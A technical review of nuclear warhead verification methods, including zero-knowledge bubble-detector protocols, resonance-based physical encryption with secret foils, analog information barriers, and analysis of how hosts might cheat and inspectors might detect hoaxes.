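Even perfect seals would protect only the items the host has put into the system. A host could present 500 genuine warheads, dismantle all of them under unbroken custody, and keep another 100 in a bunker it never declared. Every check would pass, and everything in the host's declaration would be correct, but the declaration would not be complete.

Finding the other 100 requires different evidence. Göttsche and Glaser's *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* has a chapter on reconstructing how much plutonium and enriched uranium a state has ever produced, so that inspectors can compare the total with what it declares. This is hard because the nuclear-armed states made most of their material without international monitoring. If a state had produced 100 tonnes of plutonium and inspectors could account for 99% of it, the missing tonne would be enough for about 125 weapons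 at 8 kilograms each, the amount the IAEA uses in its planning. Having the host commit cryptographically to a full list of its warheads would not help either, because it could leave out the hidden ones.

Tags can indirectly make it harder to hide warheads. DeLand and colleagues point out that a host can't safely mix hidden warheads with declared ones, because inspectors might find one without a tag. The host would need separate places to store and maintain the hidden warheads, which would cost money and give intelligence agencies more to detect.

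Göttsche and Glaser recommend that the next international exercise practise verifying that a site contains no nuclear weapons, which they consider the most urgent task. Inspectors don't need a reference warhead for this. The host usually has much less to hide about an object that isn't a weapon, and a simple neutron counter may be enough to check it, as under New START.

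## Zero-knowledge proofs applied to physical objects

An inspector with a trusted reference warhead still has to compare other items with it. Template systems such as TRIS record secret data and hide them from the inspector, who then has to trust the hidden equipment. In 2012, Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston of Princeton and Boaz Barak, a cryptographer at Microsoft Research, proposed a measurement that never records the secret data. They adapted it from zero-knowledge proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985.

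A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. Ordinary proofs usually reveal more. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, give the example of proving that a number is not prime. The obvious way is to write down its factors, but this reveals them to the verifier. A zero-knowledge proof instead uses random challenges that the prover cannot predict. The prover can answer all of them if the claim is true, but will probably fail one eventually if it is false.

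A zero-knowledge proof needs three properties. Completeness means that true claims pass. Soundness means that false claims are very likely to fail, whatever tricks the prover tries. Zero knowledge means that the verifier sees nothing she could not have produced herself beforehand. This last guarantee holds only if the claim is true and the prover follows the rules.

### Marbles in two cups

Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the method with a game. Alice has two cups that hold the same number of marbles, and wants to prove this to Bob without telling him the number. If each cup holds 30 marbles, she secretly puts 70 in each of two buckets. Bob decides which cup Alice empties into which bucket, then counts the marbles in both buckets. He finds 100 in each, as Alice said he would, and learns nothing about how many marbles the cups held.

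Now suppose the cups hold 30 and 40. If Alice puts 70 marbles in each bucket, one ends up with 110 and Bob catches her. She does better to put 70 in one bucket and 60 in the other and hope that Bob pairs them with the right cups, which he does half the time. Otherwise he finds 90 and 110, which tells him that Alice lied and that her cups differ by 10 marbles.

If they play again with freshly filled buckets, Alice has to be lucky again. Her chance of going undetected for five rounds is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, so Bob catches her about 97% of the time. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) gives the figure as 95%.

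The 97% is Bob's chance of catching Alice if she cheats. It is not the probability that the cups match, although Philippe, Barak and Glaser interpret the 50% from a single round that way in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*. That probability also depends on Bob's initial belief. If he was 90% sure that Alice was cheating, five clean rounds should still leave him about 22% sure.

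### From marbles to neutrons

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), which Glaser, Barak and Goldston published in Nature, applies the game to warheads. A source sends a beam of fast neutrons through a closed container, and an array of detectors behind it counts the neutrons that get through. Some materials block more neutrons than others, so the counts form an image, much like an X-ray. This image would reveal the design, so the protocol is meant to ensure that nobody records it during the inspection.

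The detectors are tubes of clear gel with no electronics. The gel holds tiny droplets of liquid that are hotter than their normal boiling point. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble. The bubbles stay in the gel, so the tube keeps a running total over several exposures. Pressurizing the gel turns the bubbles back into droplets, so the parties can reuse the tube.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, set out the procedure, here for one reference warhead and one other item:

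1. The inspector picks a reference warhead from a deployment site. It and the item to be checked travel to the inspection site in sealed containers.
2. The parties agree on N_max, the number of bubbles a detector would collect with nothing in the beam.
3. The inspector announces the angles and detector positions she wants to measure.
4. The host, which knows its own design, works out how many bubbles a genuine warhead would produce at each position. In private, it exposes two detectors for each position to enough neutrons to make up the difference from N_max. If a genuine warhead would produce 300 bubbles and N_max is 1,000, the host preloads both detectors with about 700. Opaque covers hide the bubbles.
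5. The inspector chooses which detector of each pair goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the other item.
6. The source exposes both items to the same number of neutrons.
7. The parties uncover the detectors and count the bubbles. If the items are the same, every detector shows about N_max.

Glaser and his co-authors tested the idea in simulations of a British test object, which is a set of nested shells made of ordinary materials and used by laboratories to calibrate imaging equipment. When they replaced its tungsten with lead, 60 to 65 detectors were enough to detect the change more than 99% of the time, using a test that wrongly rejected 5% of genuine items. Glaser and Goldston also show a simulation with only 7% of the tungsten missing.

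Neutrons of this energy, about 14 million electronvolts (MeV), are good for showing an object's shape but less good for identifying its isotopes. For example, they split uranium-235 and uranium-238 about equally well. The designers therefore planned to add detectors to the side to catch scattered and fission neutrons, and perhaps to use a second beam of lower energy. Other groups have tried to identify isotopes by their nuclear resonances, the energies at which particular nuclei absorb radiation unusually strongly.

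### Why a flat count reveals nothing

The number of bubbles varies randomly from one exposure to the next. It follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent random events, in which the variance equals the mean. Suppose a genuine warhead produces μ bubbles on average at some position. The host's preload then has a mean of N_max − μ, and the measurement adds a random number with a mean of μ. The probability that the total is k is:

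P(k) = Σ [e^−(N_max − μ) × (N_max − μ)ʲ / j!] × [e^−μ × μ^(k−j) / (k−j)!] = e^−N_max × N_max^k / k!

Here j is the number of bubbles from the preload, and the sum runs from 0 to k. The binomial theorem simplifies the sum, and μ drops out. The total has a Poisson distribution with mean N_max, whatever the warhead's design. An inspector could have generated numbers from the same distribution on a computer, so she learns nothing about the design from seeing them.

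The preload has to be random for this to work. If the host preloaded exactly 700 bubbles every time, the average total would still be 1,000, but only the 300 from the warhead would vary. The totals would scatter by about 17 instead of about 32, and an inspector with enough measurements could work out the 300 from the scatter. Preloading with a neutron source produces the right amount of randomness automatically.

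Philippe, Barak and Glaser call a physical proof perfectly zero-knowledge if the observations have the same distribution for every object that satisfies the claim. If the distributions differ, but by too little to tell apart, the proof is statistically zero-knowledge. By this definition, a trustworthy information barrier is zero-knowledge, because it shows the same green light for every genuine item. Producing that simple answer takes a complicated machine, whereas bubble detectors are simple devices that produce a long list of counts, which must not reveal anything about the design.

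New bubbles in the detectors must also look the same as preloaded ones, and the preloaded ones must not change before the inspection. The detectors' sensitivity depends on temperature, so the host must keep the temperature steady between the preload and the measurement. The inspector must have no way to measure the slight radioactivity that neutrons create in the tubes, and may count bubbles only by the agreed method.

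### The odds of passing off a hoax

A host with one hoax faces the same choice as Alice. It can prepare one set of detectors to match the hoax and another to match the reference warhead, and hope that the inspector assigns each set to the object it matches. This works half the time if the inspector assigns whole arrays of detectors. If she chooses separately within each pair, as in the procedure above, the host's odds should be much worse. If the hoax clearly differs from the reference at ten positions, she would have to make the choice the host needs at all ten, a chance of about one in 1,000.

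Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, worked out the odds for larger groups, in which the inspector assigns one detector set to each item. Suppose there are n items including the reference warhead, and s of them are hoaxes. The host's best plan is to prepare exactly s detector sets that match the hoaxes, because any other number guarantees a mismatch. There are C(n,s) ways to choose which items get those sets, and only one of them is right. If the inspector assigns them wrongly, the host can still be lucky, because random noise may hide the mismatch. Let β be the greatest chance of that. The host's chance of escaping is then at most:

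1/C(n,s) + β × [1 − 1/C(n,s)]

The bound is largest when there is one hoax or when every item except the reference is a hoax, because C(n,s) is then n. It becomes 1/n + β(1 − 1/n), which for ten items and β = 0.1 is 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19. With two hoaxes among the ten, it falls to 0.12. A host willing to cheat would therefore replace all nine items other than the reference, because this gives it nine spare warheads at the same risk as replacing one. Repeating the whole inspection with new preloads would cut the bound from 19% to under 4%.

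The inspector must also allow for genuine items that fail by chance. If an honest host passes with probability at least 1 − α, the test is useful only if a cheating host passes less often:

1/n + β(1 − 1/n) < 1 − α

Repetition can widen any gap between the two sides, but if the gap is small, the inspector needs many repetitions.

The bound somewhat overstates the host's chance of cheating undetected, because a wrong assignment creates at least two mismatches, one for a hoax and one for a genuine item, and both have to go unnoticed. But β also rests on the optimistic assumption that the inspector tests at an angle and energy where the hoax looks different. Philippe and colleagues assume that such a combination exists for every hoax that matters, but an inspector who does not know the design may have to try many combinations before she finds it.

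### Metal cubes at Princeton

Philippe and colleagues then tried the measurement at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Patterns of aluminium and steel cubes, hidden under a hood, stood in for warheads. A beam of 14 MeV neutrons passed through each pattern to a row of seven bubble detectors. The team first took ten radiographs of a reference pattern and preloaded the detectors with the complement of those radiographs. It then measured an identical pattern and four altered ones. Each result combined ten exposures, for an N_max of 1,191 bubbles.

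The score T measures deviations from N_max as the TRIS score does, but it is a sum over the seven detectors instead of an average, so a matching pattern should score about 7. P is the probability that a matching pattern would score at least as high by chance.

| Pattern under the hood | T | P |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 6.60 | 0.474 |
| Reversed left to right | 453.35 | Below 10⁻¹⁶ |
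| One steel cube added | 132.72 | Below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | 87.80 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.88 | 0.013 |

The matching pattern looked like noise. Three of the altered patterns clearly did not, and the last was borderline. Rejecting items with P below 0.05 would catch it but would also reject one genuine item in 20, while a threshold of 0.01 would let it through. Philippe and colleagues suggest a tighter criterion or repeated tests for results like this.

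The noise was also larger than the theory requires. The expected variance at each detector was 2N_max + N_ref instead of N_max, where N_ref is the secret count for the reference pattern. On average, this was about two and a half times the ideal value. The extra N_max came from calibrating the detectors with a limited number of exposures, and the N_ref came from random errors in the reference radiographs. Those errors could leak information if the host used the same radiographs for many inspections. The host can reduce these errors by taking more radiographs.

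In the experiment, a commercial instrument photographed the tubes and software counted the bubbles, with a correction for bubbles hidden behind others. The team checked the counts by eye on large prints. An inspector could do the same, but it would be slow with hundreds of detectors.

Princeton University (2016) called the experiment a "promising first experimental step". The experiment showed that preloading works and that a matching item gives a flat result within the expected noise. The team used one angle, one energy and no nuclear material. Every measurement used honest preloads, so the experiment did not test the inspector's random choice, which is what stops a host from preparing detectors to suit a hoax.

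### The Sandia review

A panel of specialists in cryptography, radiation detection and arms control examined the protocol at Sandia in September 2014. Marleau and colleagues report that the panel considered it closer to template matching than to a zero-knowledge proof in the cryptographic sense. The preload is in effect a negative of the template, and the protocol still depends on a trusted reference warhead. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues add in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* that this warhead has to be present at every inspection, which makes its chain of custody harder to maintain.

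This criticism is fair, but it concerns what the protocol proves rather than how well it protects the secret. The flat count meets the formal definition of zero knowledge for the claim that two items are identical.

The panel's concerns about leaks are more serious for a host. John Finney of University College London, quoted in Physics World, liked that an attempt to cheat may reveal classified information, because this discourages cheating. But an honest mistake can reveal it too. If the exposure time were zero, for instance, the detectors would contain only the preload, which is a negative image of the warhead.

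Smaller errors can also reveal information. Suppose the exposure is 10% too short and N_max is 1,000. A position where the warhead lets 300 neutrons register ends up with 700 + 270 = 970 bubbles, and one where it lets 600 register ends up with 400 + 540 = 940. The inspector monitors the source with her own instrument, so she knows the exposure was 10% short and can multiply the shortfalls of 30 and 60 by ten to recover the secret counts. In a single measurement, random noise of about 31 bubbles would hide most of this, but averaging 100 measurements with the same error would reduce the noise to about 3.

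Misalignment has a similar effect. If an item sits slightly to one side of where the host assumed, the edges of its parts show up as too many counts on one side and too few on the other. The panel warned that these small traces could accumulate over many inspections even if each result was accepted as flat.

Failed tests are a problem for the inspector as well. The panel thought that the parties would want to see the equipment reject a false item before they trusted it, but a rejection may expose part of the secret preload. They could test rejection with harmless objects, as in the Princeton experiment, but this would not show that the method is sensitive to the differences that matter in a warhead. Marleau and colleagues write that any result that is not flat reveals some of the preload. That claim is too strong for a failure caused only by chance, because the counts still come from the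 same distribution. But the parties may not be able to tell such a failure from a real mismatch, and would have to repeat the test under suspicion.

Repeating a measurement on a warhead takes much longer than repeating a round of a proof on a computer. The panel expected each measurement to take from tens of minutes to hours, and considered more than a few tens of measurements per object unrealistic. Princeton's ten exposures took about 40 minutes for each pattern. At that rate, five rounds with two items would take nearly seven hours, not counting the time to preload the detectors. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) notes that physical zero-knowledge systems often need specialised hardware and provide only one-time measurements.

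In cryptography, it is usually an advantage that the verifier cannot convince anyone else of what she has verified. In arms control this can be a drawback, because other states may want evidence that the host and the inspector are not colluding. The record of a flat measurement would not convince a state that was absent, since anyone could have invented the numbers. Those states would have to take part in the inspection or trust someone who did.

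The panel was more positive about the inspector's last-minute choice. It lets her test the host's preparations without seeing any secret data, and it should work with many kinds of instrument. The panel thought it could reduce how much a treaty has to rely on equipment authentication. The panel also liked that the detectors contain no secret after a successful measurement, so the inspector can take them away and check that they work.

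### Letting the host screen the results

By March 2015, Glaser and Goldston had two proposals for preventing an accident from revealing secret information. In one, the parties photograph the detectors after the measurement without developing the film. The host then examines the detectors in private. If it finds only N_max and random noise, it releases the detectors, and the inspector compares them with the photographs to check that the host has not altered them.

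The photographs prevent the host from changing a bad result, but the host could still withhold it. A cheating host that sees a mismatch could blame a misaligned container and ask to start again. Suppose the inspector requires five clean rounds with two items, which a cheating host normally has a 3% chance of passing. If the host may withdraw one result without explanation, that chance rises to 11%, and with unlimited withdrawals the host would eventually succeed. Marleau and colleagues make the general point that withholding results weakens the value of the inspector's choice. The parties would need a strict limit on withdrawals that still allows for genuine accidents.

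In the other proposal, the host keeps some of the detectors and examines them in private. If these are flat, the inspector reads the rest. This would catch an error that affects the whole array, such as a short exposure, but could miss a local one. Glaser and Goldston also let the host decide which detectors to keep. A host that knows where its hoax differs from the reference could keep the detectors for those positions, so the inspector would want at least some say in the choice.

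The 2013 procedure already included a simpler precaution, which the Sandia panel also recommended. The host can shuffle the detectors before the inspector sees them, so she learns the counts but not where they came from. Shuffling does not weaken the statistical tests that Glaser and colleagues tried, because those tests ignore position. It would not make a serious accident harmless, because after an exposure of zero the shuffled counts would still show how much of the warhead blocks many neutrons and how much blocks few. The panel left open whether even the spread of the counts could be sensitive.

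Testing many items together reduces the need for repetition. The panel had asked how quickly confidence would grow if the host presented ten items and ten preloads at once, and the bound of 0.19 is one answer. Philippe, Barak and Glaser give the example of 25 items and one reference. If the measurement detects every mismatch, a single round has a 96% chance of catching a host that hides one hoax among them. This works well for large groups of one type of warhead, but an arsenal with many types and only a few warheads of each would need more repetition.

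### What cryptographers have proved

Fisch, Freund and Naor (2014) gave the first formal treatment of zero-knowledge proofs about physical objects in *Physical Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Physical Properties*. They describe an ideal inspection in which a trusted outsider examines the objects and reports only whether the claim is true. A real protocol is secure if nobody can tell its results apart from those of the ideal one. They treat each physical step, such as sealing a bucket, as an operation with stated properties, and prove that the protocol is secure if the real operations have those properties.

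Fisch and colleagues applied this to a version of the marble game from 2012, in which Alice adds a random number of marbles instead of filling up to a known total. She prepares two pairs of buckets, and both buckets in a pair contain the same random number of marbles, from 0 to N − 1. Bob inspects one pair, and Alice empties her cups into the other. The researchers found that this version leaks a little information. If the cups are nearly empty, very low totals are possible, and Bob can infer from a total of 3 that each cup held at most 3 marbles. The leak is at most n/N, where n is the capacity of a cup, so it can be small but never zero. Alice can cheat successfully half the time, and the players cannot repeat the game with the same cups because she has emptied them.

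Their improved version removes the leak completely. Alice picks a secret random number r below N and prepares two pairs of buckets, one with r marbles in each bucket and one with r + N. She uses the first pair if adding the marbles from the cups would bring each bucket to at least N, and the second pair otherwise. With N = 100 and r = 50, cups of 70 marbles would bring each bucket in the first pair to 120, so she uses that pair. Cups of 30 would bring them only to 80, so she uses the second pair and gets 180. Every total from 100 to 199 is then equally likely, whatever the cups contain.

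To check that Alice is honest, Bob has her prepare k such sets and opens all but one. He also decides at random which cup goes into which bucket. If the cups differ, Alice can avoid detection only if Bob happens to leave the one rigged set closed and match the cups to the buckets as she needs, so her chance is at most 1/(2k), or 5% for ten sets.

This is a stronger result than an argument about one experiment, because it specifies exactly what the parties have to trust. However, the version for neutron detectors assumes that identical objects produce exactly equal counts, and real counts vary. Fisch and colleagues suggest accepting small differences, but then the inspector learns the size of the difference. A host that does not know its counts in advance also has to handle the detectors after the measurement to decide which pair to keep, and could tamper with them then. In the N_max protocol,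 the parties avoid both problems by agreeing on a total and a level of noise beforehand, but the host must predict the counts accurately.

A later paper by Fisch, Freund and Naor, *Secure Physical Computation Using Disposable Circuits*, shows that two parties can calculate any function of their physical measurements while leaking at most one extra bit of information. The method uses cheap circuits that the parties completely destroy afterwards, but it brings back the electronics that the bubble detectors were meant to avoid.

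### A detector without a preload

Sandia later designed its own version. In *Investigation into Practical Implementations of a Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau and Krentz-Wee (2017) object that a detector preloaded by the host contains a secret, so the inspector can no longer examine it before the measurement. They built an instrument called CONFIDANTE that needs no preload.

The two items stand on opposite sides of a small neutron detector. A cylindrical mask rotates around the detector, blocking neutrons in some places and letting them through in others. One half of the mask has openings exactly where the other half is solid. As the mask turns, the number of neutrons reaching the detector from each item rises and falls in a pattern that depends on the item's shape. If the items are identical and exactly opposite each other, every rise from one coincides with an equal fall from the other,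 and the total stays constant. The inspector could therefore have full access to the instrument before, during and after a successful comparison.

Because there is no preload, the host cannot tailor one to a hoax, and the inspector does not need to choose randomly between detectors. But one of the items still has to be the reference warhead, and a mismatch shows the inspector how the items differ. If only one item were in place, the instrument would produce an image of it, so the host has to make sure that neither item is ever exposed alone. The instrument also relies on neutrons that the items themselves emit, so it works much better for plutonium than for uranium.

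Marleau and Krentz-Wee tested a prototype with small californium sources and two hemispheres of plutonium dioxide, and considered the results very encouraging. Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025) describe a later demonstration of the same approach in *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*. The system raises an alarm if the neutron count falls outside agreed limits. Over twenty laboratory trials, the alarm rates were consistent with the team's model, and the team judged them high enough to encourage a host to comply. The work also included procedures intended to help the system gain acceptance at nuclear facilities.

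## Physical encryption with gamma and neutron resonances

The fast neutrons in the Princeton experiment show how much material lies in their path but reveal little about its isotopes. The host could therefore keep the shape of a part but make it from a less valuable material, such as reactor-grade instead of weapon-grade plutonium. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2018) call this an isotopic hoax in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*. In a geometric hoax, the host uses the right isotopes but arranges them in a way that would not work as a weapon. An inspector needs a measurement that detects both hoaxes.

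Resonances let a measurement distinguish between isotopes. A nucleus can hold only certain amounts of energy, which differ from one isotope to the next. It is far more likely to absorb a gamma ray that would raise it to one of these energies. It then releases the energy as new gamma rays in all directions. Physicists call this nuclear resonance fluorescence. Uranium-235 has a strong resonance at 1.733 MeV, and plutonium-239 has one at 2.431 MeV. Each resonance is only about one electronvolt wide, so another material is unlikely to have one at the same energy by chance.

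### The secret foil

*Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016) describes a method, proposed by a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), that uses these resonances without showing the inspector the warhead's own spectrum. An accelerator fires electrons into a metal target, which emits gamma rays over a continuous range of energies. The rays cross the item, where each isotope removes some of them at its own resonances. The rest strike a foil that contains the same isotopes in amounts only the host knows. Nuclei in the foil absorb some of these rays at the resonant energies and re-emit them, and a germanium detector counts the re-emitted rays. Lead shielding blocks rays that would otherwise travel directly from the item to the detector.

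The more uranium-235 the item contains, the fewer rays at 1.733 MeV reach the foil, and the weaker the foil's signal at that energy. For one resonance, a simplified version of the formula in Vavrek and colleagues' paper is:

S = K × e^(−aD) × (1 − e^(−bX))

S is the signal, D is the amount of the isotope in the item, and X is the amount in the foil. K describes the beam and the detector, and a and b describe how strongly the isotope absorbs the rays. If K, a and b all equal 1 in invented units, an item with D = 1 and a foil with X = 2 give a signal of 0.32. An item with D = 0.5 and a foil with X = 0.74 give the same signal, so an inspector who does not know X cannot tell the two cases apart. She does learn that D is at most about 1.1, because even a very thick foil cannot return more rays than reach it.

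If the parties measure the reference warhead and another item with the same foil, equal signals mean equal amounts of the isotope. The host must never let the inspector measure an empty beam, or any object she already knows, with that foil in place, because she could then use the formula to calculate X and decode every other result. If the two signals don't match, their ratio also reveals how much the items differ.

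In the lecture slides *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena*, Danagoulian has the host supply the foil, the inspector supply the detector and its electronics, and the two sides hold the reference warhead jointly. The inspector may look at the foil from outside and check that the expected peaks appear in the spectrum, since a foil without plutonium would make the test insensitive to plutonium.

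A single detector adds up all the rays that reach it, so objects of different shapes can give the same total. The parties therefore repeat the comparison, each time turning both items to the same random orientation and ideally using a new foil. The host cannot easily build a hoax that matches from every side.

The group first tested the idea in simulations of the Soviet warhead from the Black Sea experiment. *Researchers develop a 'physical cryptography' for secure and accurate accounting* (Murphy, 2016) reports that a pair of 21-second measurements caught a set of standard hoaxes more than 99.9% of the time. Kemp told Murphy that building a new weapon from scratch would be easier than passing off a fake. In a tweet quoted in FAS's *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*, Kemp called the method "the first unspoofable warhead verification system", though nobody had yet tried it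 on a physical object.

### Lead in place of uranium

Vavrek and colleagues tested the method at MIT, using stand-ins for warheads. The genuine object was a few millimetres of depleted uranium between two slabs of plastic, which represented the explosive. In the hoaxes, lead replaced all or half of the uranium. Away from the resonances, the lead blocked gamma rays about as well as the uranium it replaced. The foil contained depleted uranium and aluminium, and three detectors recorded its fluorescence for about an hour per object.

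To compare an item with its template, the team added up the count rates in six uranium peaks to get a total T, and divided the difference by its uncertainty:

ν = (T_item − T_template) / √(δ_item² + δ_template²)

A genuine item should score near 0, and the team set the alarm at 3.

| Item compared with its template | Score ν |
|---|---|
| Genuine item, measured the next day | 1.7 |
| Thinner item, all uranium replaced | 7.9 |
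| The same hoax, measured again | 9.8 |
| Thicker item, all uranium replaced | 10.7 |
| Thicker item, half the uranium replaced | 4.6 |

All four hoax measurements set off the alarm, and the genuine item did not. Away from the resonances, the spectra were so similar that an ordinary radiograph would probably have missed these hoaxes. The genuine item's value of 1.7 came mainly from small changes in the beam between the two days, so a tighter threshold would need a steadier accelerator.

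Real warheads would be much harder to measure because they block more of the beam and because the strongest resonances of uranium-235 and plutonium-239 are two to five times weaker than those used in the experiment. Vavrek and colleagues estimated the exposure needed to detect lead in several published warhead models. For the least favourable model, the MIT equipment would have to run for about a year and a half. A facility with a beam 200 times stronger and ten times as many detectors, costing around $5 million, would need about five hours. A more favourable uranium model would take 15 to 20 minutes. These times are for one orientation. The paper concludes that such a facility could verify realistic designs in under an hour, but this does not hold for its least favourable model. The 21-second figure from 2016 was for a much thinner model.

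The experiment tested no geometric hoaxes and used no weapon isotopes.

### Slow neutrons

Neutrons also have resonances. At energies of about 1 to 100 electronvolts, far below the 14 million of the Princeton beam, each isotope of uranium and plutonium absorbs neutrons at its own set of energies. These neutrons are slow enough to time. A source emits a short pulse, and a neutron that takes time t to cover a distance d has the energy

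E = m(d/t)² / 2

where m is its mass. If few neutrons arrive at a particular time, something in their path has absorbed that energy, and the pattern of such dips identifies the isotopes.

Hecla and Danagoulian (2018), in *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena*, combined this with a mask. The mask is thick where the plutonium component is thin and vice versa, so every path through the two crosses the same amount of material, and together they should look like a flat plate. The host also chooses the mask's isotopes. In one set of simulations in Danagoulian's slides, a component with 93% plutonium-239 and a mask with 71% gave the same spectrum as a component with 70% and a mask with 98%. 100,000 neutrons were enough to expose a component made of reactor-grade plutonium.

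Hecla and Danagoulian call this a physical zero-knowledge proof, but the simulations show only that the image matched that of a real flat plate within the random noise expected from 100,000 neutrons. Scattered neutrons made the image slightly uneven, so a longer exposure, which would reduce the noise, might reveal a difference. The host would therefore have to limit the exposure.

*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) replaced the shaped mask with a plain filter of secret composition, and the image with a reading from a single detector. Engel and Danagoulian tested this at an accelerator at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute with a flight path of about 15 metres. They used molybdenum and tungsten in place of plutonium-239 and plutonium-240. The reference was a cylinder with nine parts molybdenum to one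 part tungsten. Each measurement took about five minutes. The table gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

| Object | 0° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine copy | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Right shape, wrong proportions (two hoaxes) | 0.00 | – | – |
| Right thickness along the beam, wrong shape | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The object with the wrong shape passed from the front, as the team had intended, and failed as soon as they turned it. This is good evidence that rotation works, though only against one geometric hoax. Engel and Danagoulian note that some hollow objects of different sizes would still match if the parties turned them only about their centres, so they recommend random shifts as well.

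A secret filter also gives the host new ways to cheat. For instance, the host could make the filter so opaque that too few neutrons get through to show a difference, so the parties would agree on a minimum count rate. The filter also has to hide which elements the item contains, since every dip in the spectrum points to one. Engel and Danagoulian suggest that the host put samples of every element with a resonance in the agreed range into the filter, so that a dip could come from either the filter or the item.

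The main practical drawback is that hydrogen in the explosive blocks most slow neutrons. With current neutron sources, the host would first have to take the warhead apart and present only the plutonium component. The inspector would then need custody arrangements to show that the component came from the declared warhead.

### From an accelerator to a two-metre system

An inspection team cannot bring a large accelerator. *Neutron Resonance Transmission Analysis with a Compact Deuterium-Tritium Neutron Generator* (Klein, Naqvi and colleagues, 2021) reported the first demonstration of the technique with a small commercial generator. The team identified silver, cadmium, tungsten, indium and depleted uranium in tens of minutes, over a flight path of about 2.6 metres. The generator's pulses are longer than an accelerator's, which makes the timing less precise, so the method works best below about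 50 electronvolts, where the most useful uranium and plutonium resonances lie.

In *Isotopic Measurements of SNM using a Portable Neutron Resonance Transmission System*, Zalavadia, Klein and colleagues (2026) shortened the path to two metres and measured real nuclear material at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. They recorded data for an hour with each item in the beam and an hour without it. For highly enriched uranium, the software estimated 94.6% uranium-235, close to the true 93.2%, but put the total amount of uranium about 25% too low. For reactor-grade plutonium, it estimated 23.0% plutonium-240, with an uncertainty of 1.4 points, but the true figure was 18.5%. The estimate was accurate enough to recognise reactor-grade material, though the stated uncertainty was too small.

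The team used no encrypting foil. From an unprotected spectrum like theirs, an inspector with the same software could determine the isotopic composition that a host wants to hide.

### A barrier made of 500 parts

One response is to record less. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) built a circuit that counts only neutrons arriving within an agreed window of time and never records a spectrum. It has no software or microchips and consists of about 500 separate components, such as resistors, capacitors and single transistors. Each is about a centimetre in size, so the parties can X-ray it, test it or cut it open.

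The circuit measures time with a capacitor. Each pulse from the neutron generator empties the capacitor, and a steady current then refills it, so its voltage rises with the time since the pulse. One comparator opens the window when the voltage reaches a set level, and a second closes it at a higher level. The operators set both levels with small adjustable resistors, which control the window's timing to within 10 billionths of a second, and then disconnect the oscilloscope they used to check the levels.

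The detector's signal enters an amplifier made of 15 components. A transistor in the amplifier diverts the signal to ground outside the window. Inside the window, the signal passes to a stage that accepts only pulses of the height that neutrons produce, which removes most gamma rays. A row of lights then shows the count in binary, and the operator times the run with a stopwatch. Only the amplifier's 15 components carry the detector's full signal, so the host can concentrate on them when looking for leaks.

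The team tested the circuit on a thin plate of highly enriched uranium, which played the reference item, and on a plate of depleted uranium, which played the hoax. Strips of uranium with an intermediate enrichment served as the encrypting foil. One window, from 54 to 58 microseconds, covered a uranium-235 resonance at 8.8 electronvolts. The other, from 95 to 105 microseconds, covered energies where neither uranium-235 nor uranium-238 has a resonance. Dividing the first count rate by the second prevents a host from imitating the dip with a material that absorbs neutrons of all energies. The results from 4 September were:

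| Plate | Count on the resonance | Count off the resonance | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched | 2,321 in 4,424 seconds | 3,713 in 2,645 seconds | 0.374 |
| Depleted | 1,383 in 2,207 seconds | 2,918 in 2,243 seconds | 0.482 |

Two runs from 2 September brought the combined ratio for enriched uranium to 0.372. The difference between the plates, divided by its uncertainty, is

(0.482 − 0.372) / √(0.0081² + 0.016²) ≈ 6

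Chance would produce a difference of six standard deviations about once in a billion tries.

This figure leaves out three runs from 3 September, when the generator was unstable. On that day the ratios were about 0.389 and 0.453, only three standard deviations apart. Pooling all seven runs still gives a difference of more than six standard deviations if their errors are purely random, so the omission did not create the result. But in an inspection, allowing the parties to discard a bad day afterwards would give the host a way to withdraw results it disliked. The team plans to count in both windows at once, so that a slow drift in the generator affects both equally and cancels out.

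The test objects were flat plates at opposite extremes of enrichment, much simpler than a warhead component. The team had no plutonium and tested no geometric hoaxes. Kowitt and colleagues expect the method to work on plutonium with different windows. They acknowledge that someone could tamper with a simple component, and that the parties would still have to authenticate the detector, its power supply and the neutron generator.

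The circuit limits what the inspector sees, and the foil disguises the counts that remain. The limit works only if the windows stay where the parties agreed to put them. In a separate test on tungsten, the team moved a narrow window across a resonance from run to run and reproduced the shape of the dip. An inspector who could choose enough windows could rebuild the spectrum in the same way.

### How secret is an encrypted signal?

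A foil hides how much of an isotope is in the item by adding an unknown amount of its own. But most isotopes have several resonances, and each peak in the spectrum gives the inspector another equation about the same item and foil. With enough peaks, she may have as many equations as unknowns. An MIT master's thesis, *Estimating warhead design properties from multiple resonances in physical cryptographic warhead verification*, simulated this attack on simple warhead models. Its estimates of uranium-235 and plutonium-239 from a single measurement were almost always off by less than 100%, which is rough but still more than the host meant to reveal. Lowering the beam's maximum energy made the plutonium estimates much worse.

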